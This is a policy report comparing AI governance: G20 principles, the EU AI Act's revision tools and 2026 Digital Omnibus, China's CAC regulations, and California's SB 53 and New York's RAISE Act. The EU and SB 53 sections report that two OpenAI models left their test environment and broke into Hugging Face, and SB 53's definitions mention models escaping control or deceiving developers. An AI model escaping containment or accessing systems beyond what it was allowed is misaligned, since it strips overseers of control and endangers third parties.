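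The claim probably comes from the US position before the talks. On the day the meeting opened, a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI (Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting*, 2026). Either the other governments did not accept this or the United States dropped it. The preference for existing rules still makes a new regulator harder to justify, but a government that finds a gap in its laws could create a regulator without contradicting the principles.

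This matters because national governments cite the G20's language when they act, even though the G20 cannot compel anyone, as Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. The text's loose wording also helps explain why China, Russia and the European Union could all accept it. The EU already has an AI Act, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Bloomberg after the meeting that governments should also prepare together for the risks of AI. G20 leaders are due to consider the principles at their summit in Florida in December 2026.

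陳 reports that unnamed European officials fear the principles will weaken regulation in the name of competition. Britain's record gives some support to the suspicion that flexibility can mean inaction. In 2016 a parliamentary committee wanted more study before any regulation of AI, and ten years later Britain still has no law written specifically for developers of the most powerful models.

Supporters reply that governments should gather evidence before they legislate. This is reasonable if someone collects the evidence and must act on it by a set date. A firm in the FCA's sandbox has about six months to run its test and three more to report the results, and the Montreal Protocol's expert panels must report at least every four years. The Carolina Principles set no deadline for reviewing a rule and do not require any government to report what it has learned.

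## How the EU AI Act provides for its own revision

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses, imposes strict duties on uses it classifies as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Unlike the Carolina Principles, it sets dates by which officials must review it, and it lets the European Commission change some parts without a new law. But its first substantial revision, in July 2026, went through the ordinary legislative procedure, and much of it postponed duties that had not yet taken effect.

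### The draft that ChatGPT overtook

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It would have required makers of software for ranking job applicants to manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight, but would have required almost nothing of spam filter makers. The draft avoided tying the law to particular techniques so that the law would still work when the techniques changed.

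ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The model behind it can write a poem, compare job applications or suggest a diagnosis, so it fits every category or none. Reading "intended purpose" broadly did not help, because the developer of such a model may have no particular purpose in mind. Legislators therefore added a chapter that bases a developer's duties on what its model can do, with the amount of computation used in training as a first test. They argued over the chapter until the last days of the negotiations in December 2023, after France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules for these models.

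Lawmakers could add the chapter because the act was still a draft. Under the adopted act, the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list on its own, but a list of uses cannot cover a model without a fixed use. Anything beyond that requires a new proposal and a new round of negotiations. Schrepel (2025) argues in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* that the episode proves nobody can write a technology law that stays right without being changed. The episode at least shows that broad wording works well for new examples of a familiar kind but badly when the law's categories are wrong.

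The EU can still amend a law after adopting it, and the 2026 revision took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. But governments agree more readily to postpone duties than to impose new ones on the world's largest technology companies, so if the Act had been adopted without its chapter on general-purpose models, adding one would probably have taken much longer.

### Five ways to change the rules

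| Means | What it can change | Who decides | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | High-risk uses within existing headings, the compute threshold, required paperwork | The Commission | Parliament or the Council, the body of national governments |
| Scheduled review | Nothing directly | The Commission writes a report | Nobody, but nobody has to act on it |
| Technical standard | How companies can prove that they comply | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The Commission, by withholding official recognition |
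| Code of practice | How developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply | Independent experts write it, and the Commission assesses it | Any company can decline to sign |
| Full amendment | Anything in the act | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | The Commission, Parliament or the Council |

Delegated acts are the quickest way to change binding rules. Suppose the Commission wanted to classify AI tutors for young children as high-risk:

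1. It consults experts, including those from national governments, and has to show that the tutors are at least as risky as the uses already on the list.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
3. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the change becomes law.

An objection needs the votes of 361 of Parliament's 720 members, or of 20 of the 27 governments in the Council, together representing 65% of the EU's population. A delegated act takes effect unless one of the two institutions has such a majority against it, whereas an ordinary law needs a majority in both. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made that year's changes, restates the rule that this power renews automatically every five years unless one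 of them opposes it.

The Commission can add AI tutors to the high-risk list because education is already one of the list's eight headings. It could not add companion chatbots for lonely adults, because they fit under none of the headings. A new heading requires a full amendment, as does a new ban, a higher fine or a different definition of AI. The Commission can also remove a high-risk use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that the general level of protection does not fall, contrary to Schrepel's complaint that it can only add them.

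Parliament had wanted to let the Commission change the headings too. Tekla Emborg supported such wide delegation in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). She conceded that it weakens input legitimacy, because elected politicians no longer have to approve each change, but argued that their right to object preserves democratic control and that quicker updates bring better results. Her argument is persuasive for narrow changes that politicians have time to study. Her answer to worries about legal certainty, that the EU invests heavily in AI research, is weaker because this funding does not help companies predict what the law will require in three years.

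The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer then has to assess and reduce the most serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has to amend the threshold by delegated act as the technology develops, because more efficient training makes any fixed figure out of date. It can also designate a model below the threshold by a separate decision, for instance because of its number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose the most serious risks.

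The act requires frequent reviews, but a review does not itself change the law. Article 112 requires the European Commission to check every year whether the lists of high-risk and banned uses need changing. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on the headings in the high-risk list, the transparency duties and the system of supervision. A report on the whole act is due by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", but it decides whether they are.

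### Schrepel's comparison of eight laws

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, compared the AI Act with seven other EU digital laws from 2022–2024, on subjects from online platforms to computer chips, and published the full comparison in 2026. He asked 14 questions about the text of each law, in four groups: how regulators observe the law's effects, what prompts a revision, which parts regulators can change and how, and who learns from experience.

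| Feature | The eight laws | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to monitor effects | About three quarters | Yes, for example annual reports on police use of live facial recognition |
| Fixed review dates | Nearly all, typically every three to five years | Every year for some parts and every four years for others |
| Real-time data for regulators | Only the Digital Services Act, for the largest platforms | No |
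| Reports that computers can process | Two laws | No |
| Defined signs that a revision is due | Two laws | Yes, but the Commission decides whether to act on them |
| Power to start a revision | The Commission alone in all eight | The Commission alone, with advice from a board of member states |

The AI Act does better than most of the eight laws Schrepel assesses. It has an AI Office inside the Commission, a board of national representatives that can recommend changes, and a forum where companies, researchers and campaign groups give advice. It also requires more consultation. Schrepel still concludes that legislators built "sensors without reflexes" in all eight, meaning that they made regulators collect information but seldom required anybody to act on it.

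The method is limited because it scores what a law permits, and a law with many review clauses may still never improve. The Commission's monopoly is also less of an oversight by the drafters than it appears, because the EU treaties generally let only the Commission propose legislation.

Schrepel's remedy has four parts. Basic rights and definitions should stay in the main law, and technical details should be quick to change. Regulators should receive continuous, standardised data. More people should be able to trigger a review, and some events should trigger one automatically, such as an agreed number of harmful incidents. After a review, officials would have to propose a change or justify leaving the rule alone. Expert bodies should keep a public record of each change and the reasons for it.

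In one of his examples, governments representing 35% of the EU's population could demand a review. Germany, France and Belgium could do it together. The Commission would no longer control when a problem is reviewed, though it would still decide what to propose.

Schrepel himself worries that rules that change too easily become arbitrary and prevent companies from planning. He answers that the procedure for change can be predictable even when the rule is not. A company can prepare if it knows when reviews happen, which indicators matter and who decides.

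A medical device maker that knows a review will take place in 2028 still does not know which tests its device will have to pass in 2029. Automatic triggers also make the timing uncertain, because nobody knows when the indicator will reach the agreed level. Companies that supply the data would also have a reason to report fewer incidents if more reports led to stricter rules. The Montreal Protocol limits uncertainty by allowing adjustments only for chemicals already on its lists and giving months of notice, and Schrepel's scheme would need similar limits.

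The Commission proposed a trigger of this kind in November 2025, when it sought to postpone the high-risk duties. The duties would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other guidance were ready, or by fixed final dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and kept the final dates. Companies got a longer delay than they might have had under the Commission's plan, and they know when the duties will start.

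### Writing the code of practice

The chapter on general-purpose models states broad duties, such as reducing serious risks, and leaves the practical detail to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups commented. The experts published three drafts but missed the deadline of 2 May 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties took effect.

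The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Under it, developers should decide in advance which risks they would accept, in many cases have outside experts test their models, and report serious incidents by set deadlines.

About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. The large Chinese developers did not sign either.

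A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the act and must show in another way that it complies. Signing gives a company a clearer route to compliance and, the Commission has promised, simpler supervision, but not immunity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service updated in October 2026, notes that only official technical standards create a legal presumption that a company complies. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, so the code has been filling that gap.

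Experts can revise a code more easily than legislators can revise a statute. The companies the code covers also helped to shape it, which is both a strength and a weakness. Campaign groups complained that model developers had better access to the drafters than they did, and any developer that disliked a strict draft could threaten not to sign. The 2026 revision removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU, because legislators reasoned that codes have too little legal effect to need such approval. This changed little in practice, but it removed one way to make a voluntary code apply more widely.

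### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

For high-risk systems, the act sets the results a company must achieve, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", and technical standards are meant to specify how to achieve them. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. According to Parliament's researchers, the first standard, on how AI companies should manage quality, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still under development.

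National governments were late too. Each of the 27 member states was supposed to name a single contact point for supervision by August 2025, but only eight had told the Commission of theirs by March 2026, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai.

The high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026 without the Digital Omnibus on AI, a companion to the package that would amend the GDPR. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Negotiators had expected a deal in April but disagreed about how the act should treat products that already have their own safety laws (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Until the summer, careful companies had to prepare for a deadline that would probably not apply.

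| Subject | Act of 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and policing | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
| AI in industrial machinery | The act's own high-risk duties | Similar duties, which the Commission must write into machinery law |
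| Staff knowledge of AI | Employers ensure a sufficient level | Employers support it, without guaranteeing any level |
| Fake sexual images of real people, and child abuse images | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems made to produce them or lacking reasonable safeguards, from 2 December 2026 |

Listing the Novichok agents and tightening the CFC limits at Copenhagen both took much longer than eight months, even though they used simplified procedures. A fixed rule can evidently change quickly when most governments want it to, whether the change loosens the rule or, like the ban on sexual deepfakes, makes it stricter. Parliament and the Council added that ban to the Commission's proposal during the negotiations, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of such images.

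### The AI Office starts to enforce

The AI Office has supervised general-purpose models since August 2025 but could not punish anyone for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model, order changes, restrict the model's sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes this change as the end of a grace period.

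The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent developers requests for information about how they comply. Those with the most capable models had to answer additional questions about serious risks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls the Office's earlier approach very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects developers to have their documents ready. He represents such developers, so he has seen the change at first hand but also has a commercial interest in how they respond. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, who may notice a violation long before an inspector does.

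Requesting documents is the mildest of the Office's powers. To use the stronger ones, it needs people who can examine a frontier model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Ireland's data protection authority has several times as many staff and has still struggled to supervise some of the same companies.

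OpenAI confirmed that in July 2026 two of its models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the incident from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but developers that ignored it could not be fined. Benifei wants the Office to use its new powers more actively.

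The Omnibus expands the Office's duties by making it solely responsible for most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, its inspectors can enter company offices in the EU, copy records and question staff. The Office can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate, and can recover the cost of an investigation from one that broke the rules. The law requires that the Office have "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the normal budget negotiations. The new American policy on DNA screening similarly assigns duties without guaranteeing enough money to carry them out.

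The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the same institution proposes changes to the act, writes the delegated acts, assesses the code of practice and punishes violations. This makes it easier to improve the rules based on experience. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based, and a case against one of them could become a bargaining chip.

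### Learning from experience or giving in

The official explanation for the postponement is that legislators were adjusting the law to what they had learned. The standards that companies needed to follow did not exist, and in many countries no authority was ready to answer their questions or check their work. Enforcing the duties on time would have raised costs without much improving safety. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the changes help companies to comply while keeping the law's main provisions. The new bans also support this explanation, since legislators were responding to a harm that had become much more visible since 2024.

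It is equally plausible that the Commission gave in to industry pressure. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one. The justification was that the standards were late. Company employees sit on many of the committees that write those standards, so an industry that wanted a delay had some influence over the work, though I know of no evidence that anyone slowed it down on purpose.

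Critics who find the act too strict are also dissatisfied. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone the excessive demands on high-risk systems without removing them. On this view, the EU only gained time, without learning or fully giving in.

The reasons differ from one change to another. Missing standards justify a delay, but legislators gave a different reason, the burden on small companies, for no longer requiring employers to ensure that their staff understand AI. More importantly, the high-risk duties have never applied, so nobody could have learned whether they protect people or what they cost in practice. The EU learned that its own institutions were late, which is useful to know but does not show whether the rules are good.

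The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. One unit sold before the duties begin exempts later copies of the same model. A recruitment system that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting the requirements. The exemption is limited because most AI products change often, but it gives makers a reason to leave an old design unchanged. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

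The first standard appeared in October 2026, 14 months before the new deadline. If the others are late again, the same argument for postponement can be made again, and companies that spent money to meet the original deadline will have learned that waiting was cheaper.

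## China's rapid rule-making for algorithms and AI

China's ministries regulate AI one application at a time, without a general law like the EU's AI Act. Most of the main regulations have taken effect within a year of the first public draft. In June 2019 a committee of experts under the science ministry listed "agile governance" among eight principles for AI, meaning that risks should be found and resolved promptly while the technology develops. China pursues agility through short, binding regulations, most of them from an agency that also runs internet censorship, whereas Britain relies on supervised trials and guidance.

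### One application at a time

That agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which doubles as an office of the Communist Party. Its method has four steps:

1. The CAC picks an application that worries officials or the public and drafts a regulation under existing statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. A ministry-level regulation needs no vote in the legislature.
2. It publishes the draft and takes comments for about a month.
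3. It revises the text and usually issues it jointly with other ministries.
4. It reuses the same tools, such as registration and labels, in the next regulation.

| Subject | Draft published | In force | Days between | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 186 | Register the algorithm, let users switch off personalised suggestions |
| Synthetic media | January 2022 | January 2023 | 347 | Register the algorithm, label realistic fakes |
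| Generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 126 | Use lawful training data, pass a security assessment |
| Labelling of AI content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 352 | Add visible and hidden labels |
| Humanlike AI | December 2025 | July 2026 | 200 | Prevent emotional dependence |

These five regulations took about eight months on average, roughly as long as the EU took to amend its AI Act in 2026. The Act itself took about 40 months, though it covers far more than any one of these regulations. The CAC is sometimes slower. It published draft rules on facial recognition in August 2023, but they did not take effect until June 2025.

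The rules on recommendation algorithms apply to news feeds, short videos, search results and online shops. Companies may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). For example, a travel site can't raise the fare for a loyal customer because its software predicts she will pay. The rules also protect couriers' pay and rest. These protections followed a Chinese magazine's 2020 report that delivery apps were pushing riders into dangerous driving.

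The 2025 labelling rules extended a duty from the rules on synthetic media. An AI-generated video now needs a visible notice, and hidden data in the file that identify the company whose service made it. When somebody uploads the video, the platform has to check for the hidden data and tell viewers what it finds. If the data are missing but the platform detects other traces of AI, it marks the video as suspected AI content.

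### The generative AI measures

The CAC published its draft on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and closed the consultation on 10 May. Seven agencies issued the final text in July, and it took effect on 15 August. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began two years later. The final text, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), differs substantially from the draft, which DigiChina translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

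| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No exemption | Exempt unless the public can use the service |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | "Effective measures" to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
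| Forbidden output | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model, with no deadline, and report to the authorities |
| Overuse | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Profiling of users | Forbidden | No specific ban |
| Fines where other laws set none | 10,000–100,000 yuan (about $1,400–14,000) | None, but officials can suspend the service |

No company could have fully obeyed the draft, because a language model produces likely words and its developer cannot guarantee that they are true. The CAC did not publish the comments it received, so outsiders have to infer them from public statements by companies and legal experts, as Sun and Zeng do in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. Other parts of the government probably also wanted a milder text. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but the planning, science and industry ministries, which are responsible for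 promoting new technology, were among the agencies that joined it in issuing the final version.

The law firm network TAGAlliances calls the final rules softer and friendlier to business. That is accurate for developers, but ordinary users lost the ban on profiling, and adults lost their protection against overuse. A company that finds someone using its service illegally must now also keep records and inform the authorities. The CAC must have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

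The political requirements barely changed. Output must still uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not incite subversion or separatism. The July text no longer forbids content that might upset the economic order, but it does forbid content that harms the nation's image. Companies and scholars apparently influenced how much the rules would cost but had very little say in what chatbots may say about the government.

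### What companies disclose

China runs two filing systems that are easy to confuse. One, the algorithm registry, dates from 2022 and lists thousands of algorithms. A company tells the Cyberspace Administration of China what type of algorithm it uses, in which product and for what purpose, and submits its own assessment of the risks. The public can look up the company, the product and a short description of how the algorithm works, but not the code or the risk assessment.

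Generative AI services go through a second and much more demanding review:

1. The company tests its model and writes a security report. It sends this to the CAC's provincial office with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its instructions to the people who label training data.
2. The provincial office checks the documents and tries out the model.
3. The national CAC carries out its own review and, if satisfied, issues a filing number.
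4. The company displays the model's name and number in its product.

Officially this is a filing, but it works much like a licence, because a company that needs a filing number cannot lawfully launch without one. A developer that only builds on somebody else's approved model, for example to make a homework helper, has a lighter duty to register with the local office.

In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical thresholds for the assessment. Testers must ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Some of the permitted questions are about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by blocking politics altogether and needs a model that gives answers officials accept.

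By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reported 1,245 ten months later, along with 955 registered applications, in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The review has evidently not stopped companies from launching products, but the CAC does not publish how many services it rejected, how long the others waited, or what they had to change.

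Many products never enter the system. By July 2026 the CAC had acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of an enforcement campaign and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊（2026.07.01-2026.07.31）* (2026). The number of products is more than six times the number of services and applications on the two generative AI lists, although a "product" in the campaign may be much smaller than a chatbot.

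### Companion chatbots

China's regulation of humanlike AI, in force since 15 July 2026, is the most responsive example of its rapid rule-making. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. Companies must now remind users to take a break after two hours, warn those who seem dependent that they are talking to a machine, and intervene if someone is in extreme distress.

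China's rules for human-like AI interaction services mostly use existing regulatory tools. Guo (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, lists security assessments and algorithm filing among the requirements, along with plans for an AI sandbox and the usual ban on subversive content. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that providers send their assessments to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when they reach one million registered or 100,000 monthly users.

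The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the draft might cover only companion apps or almost every chatbot. The final text partly resolves this ambiguity by applying to "sustained emotional interaction" and exempting customer service, office assistants, education and research.

Even so, the largest companies chose not to test the boundary. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would close the personalised agents in Doubao and Qwen on the day the rules took effect. ByteDance gave Doubao users until 15 October to export their conversations before it deleted them. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that some users objected because they had kept the same companion for a long time. ByteDance cited only a "product adjustment", and an analyst Ma and Zhang interviewed thought the companies also wanted to stop spending on features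 that earned little, so the rules may not be the only reason. One of the 133 generative AI services that completed the national filing in September and October was a humanlike service.

### A general law, still in preparation

The State Council, China's cabinet, planned to submit a draft AI law in both 2023 and 2024, but dropped it from its plan for 2025, according to Geopolitechs. In March 2026 the head of the legislature promised only more research. On 3 November an official of the planning agency said China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation but gave no date, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

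Officials also keep adding narrower rules and proposals. In March 2026 they issued measures telling organisations whose AI work raises ethical risks to set up review committees. In July the CAC proposed revising the State Council's 2000 regulation on internet services, and CCTV News reported that the draft would bar serious offenders from the industry. On 26 November the national data agency proposed that companies could face less or no liability for harmful output if they had taken reasonable precautions (Yicai's *国家数据局征求意见* (2026)). The Supreme People's Court similarly holds providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*.

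A general AI law would make some duties more predictable, since companies now have to piece them together from several regulations, a court opinion and technical standards. It could also raise penalties. A ministry acting alone can generally set fines of no more than 100,000 yuan, so the CAC relies on other statutes for large fines and on its power to suspend a service. But a statute would be harder to correct, and its drafters would have to answer broad questions, such as how to define AI, that narrow regulations can leave open.

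### Is the speed worth having?

Supporters of the Chinese method can point to the regulators' competence. Regulators began with products that people already used and harms they already complained about, learned from each regulation before writing the next, and withdrew demands that nobody could meet. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes the 2026 texts as filling gaps in the generative AI measures, which barely covered agents or emotional chatbots. Filling such gaps would be harder in the EU, where adding companion chatbots to the AI Act's high-risk list would take a full amendment.

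But the CAC can move this fast partly because nobody outside the party and government can stop it. It doesn't have to answer the comments it receives. Chinese courts can review a penalty against a particular company, but they can't strike down a ministry's regulation the way European judges struck down two arrangements for sending data to the United States. Voters can't remove the officials responsible. Journalists can sometimes draw attention to a harm, as they did with the couriers, but they work under the same censors and can't campaign against the censorship rules.

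The lack of checks explains only part of the speed. A month of consultation and a few months of redrafting would be possible in a democracy, and the European Commission's delegated acts can be similarly quick. But the Commission, unlike the CAC, cannot choose a new subject and impose new duties on it without asking a legislature. Other governments could copy the narrow scope, the published drafts and the reuse of familiar tools while keeping the right of legislatures to object and courts to review. They would lose some speed, mostly on subjects where people disagree about whether to regulate at all.

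Censorship is harder to separate from the rest. The same assessment checks whether a chatbot insults ethnic minorities and whether it gives an unapproved account of Chinese politics, and a company that builds good filters for one purpose can use them for the other. Censorship also weakens the evidence that people accept the rules. Many Chinese parents may well welcome limits on companion chatbots, but nobody can reliably measure consent where it is risky to criticize the government openly.

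### What foreigners can verify

A foreign government can read the regulations and the lists of approved services. It can also question Chinese chatbots, check downloaded videos for hidden labels, and test any model whose developer has released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Foreign companies that sell AI services in China see part of the process from inside. Apple has completed the filing for its AI service there, according to a headline on Yicai's *9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

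Outsiders cannot see the security reports, the officials' test results or the reasons for a refusal. Inspectors from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) must keep business and state secrets confidential, as inspectors of chemical plants must. But they answer only to the Chinese government, while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons answer to a body of 193 states. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the CAC acted against 14,000 products, or find out whether it treated state-owned companies like private ones.

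Even with full access to the files, other governments would lack information about much of what worries them. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks, mostly forbidden political content, discrimination, and violations of commercial or personal rights. It mentions biological and chemical weapons only in a general warning and includes no test for them. The generative AI measures exempt research until the public can use the result, so a company could train a dangerous model and keep it for internal use without filing anything under them. In September 2026, the government published the third version of a broader AI safety framework, which China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) describes as a set of principles. Any promise China makes about dangerous models in its talks with the United States would need a separate means of verification.

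## California's AI transparency law and proposals for licensed private inspectors

California requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, but does not tell them which safety measures to take. The law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state. SB 53 does not provide for inspectors, and some researchers and legislators want the government to license private firms to inspect these companies.

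### From a veto to a disclosure law

An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), it would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm, and to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

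In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computation used to train them. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the public could get a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. An expert group he convened then recommended more transparency, and he signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

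| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations and a cost of over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety measures | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and the ability to shut a model down | Whatever the developer promises in its own published framework |
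| Outside audit | Every year | None, but the developer must report how far outsiders took part in its tests |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Who can change the compute threshold | A state agency, from 2027 | The legislature |

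According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. This made the law easier for the industry to accept. It also avoids the mistake of fixing one year's best safety practice in statute.

Newsom's main objection to the bill he vetoed applies equally to the law he signed, because SB 53 uses the same number of operations to determine which models it covers. He had also called adaptability critical, but the vetoed bill was more adaptable in this respect because an agency could have revised that number without a vote.

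### What a developer has to do

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

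Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

1. It publishes a framework explaining which capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages risks from using the model internally. It reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes any important change, with reasons, within 30 days.
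2. By the time it releases the model, it publishes a report on the intended uses, the restrictions, and the results of its risk assessments.
3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
4. It reports critical safety incidents to the same office by the deadlines in the table. Members of the public can report incidents too.
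5. It must not punish employees who work on these risks for warning the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. It must also give them an anonymous channel inside the company and tell them every month what it has done about their warning.

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the company writes the framework itself and can weaken it by publishing a new version with a justification. A cautious lawyer would advise it to promise little in the first place. Public criticism is the main deterrent to weak promises, and it works better on companies that care about their reputation for safety.

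SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. The theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, so if a foreign intelligence service stole a company's most dangerous model, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models injured nobody, so SB 53 would have required a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Reports on near misses like this one would be among the most useful a regulator could receive.

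For the smallest company subject to it, the maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, which is less than a day's sales. Only the attorney general can seek the fine. Developers that exceed the compute threshold but have less revenue must report incidents and publish a shorter report, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of incidents without company names. By 1 January each year, starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training starts that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature must pass a new law to adopt a recommendation, whereas the European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold itself.

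### New York and the federal attempts to override state laws

New York's RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's signature when MultiState (2025) suggested that two similar state laws would be harder for Congress to override than one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and is creating an office in its financial regulator to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the maximums in the version the legislature first passed.

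Preemption is the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Republicans in Washington have tried several times to use it against state AI rules.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ban of up to ten years on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
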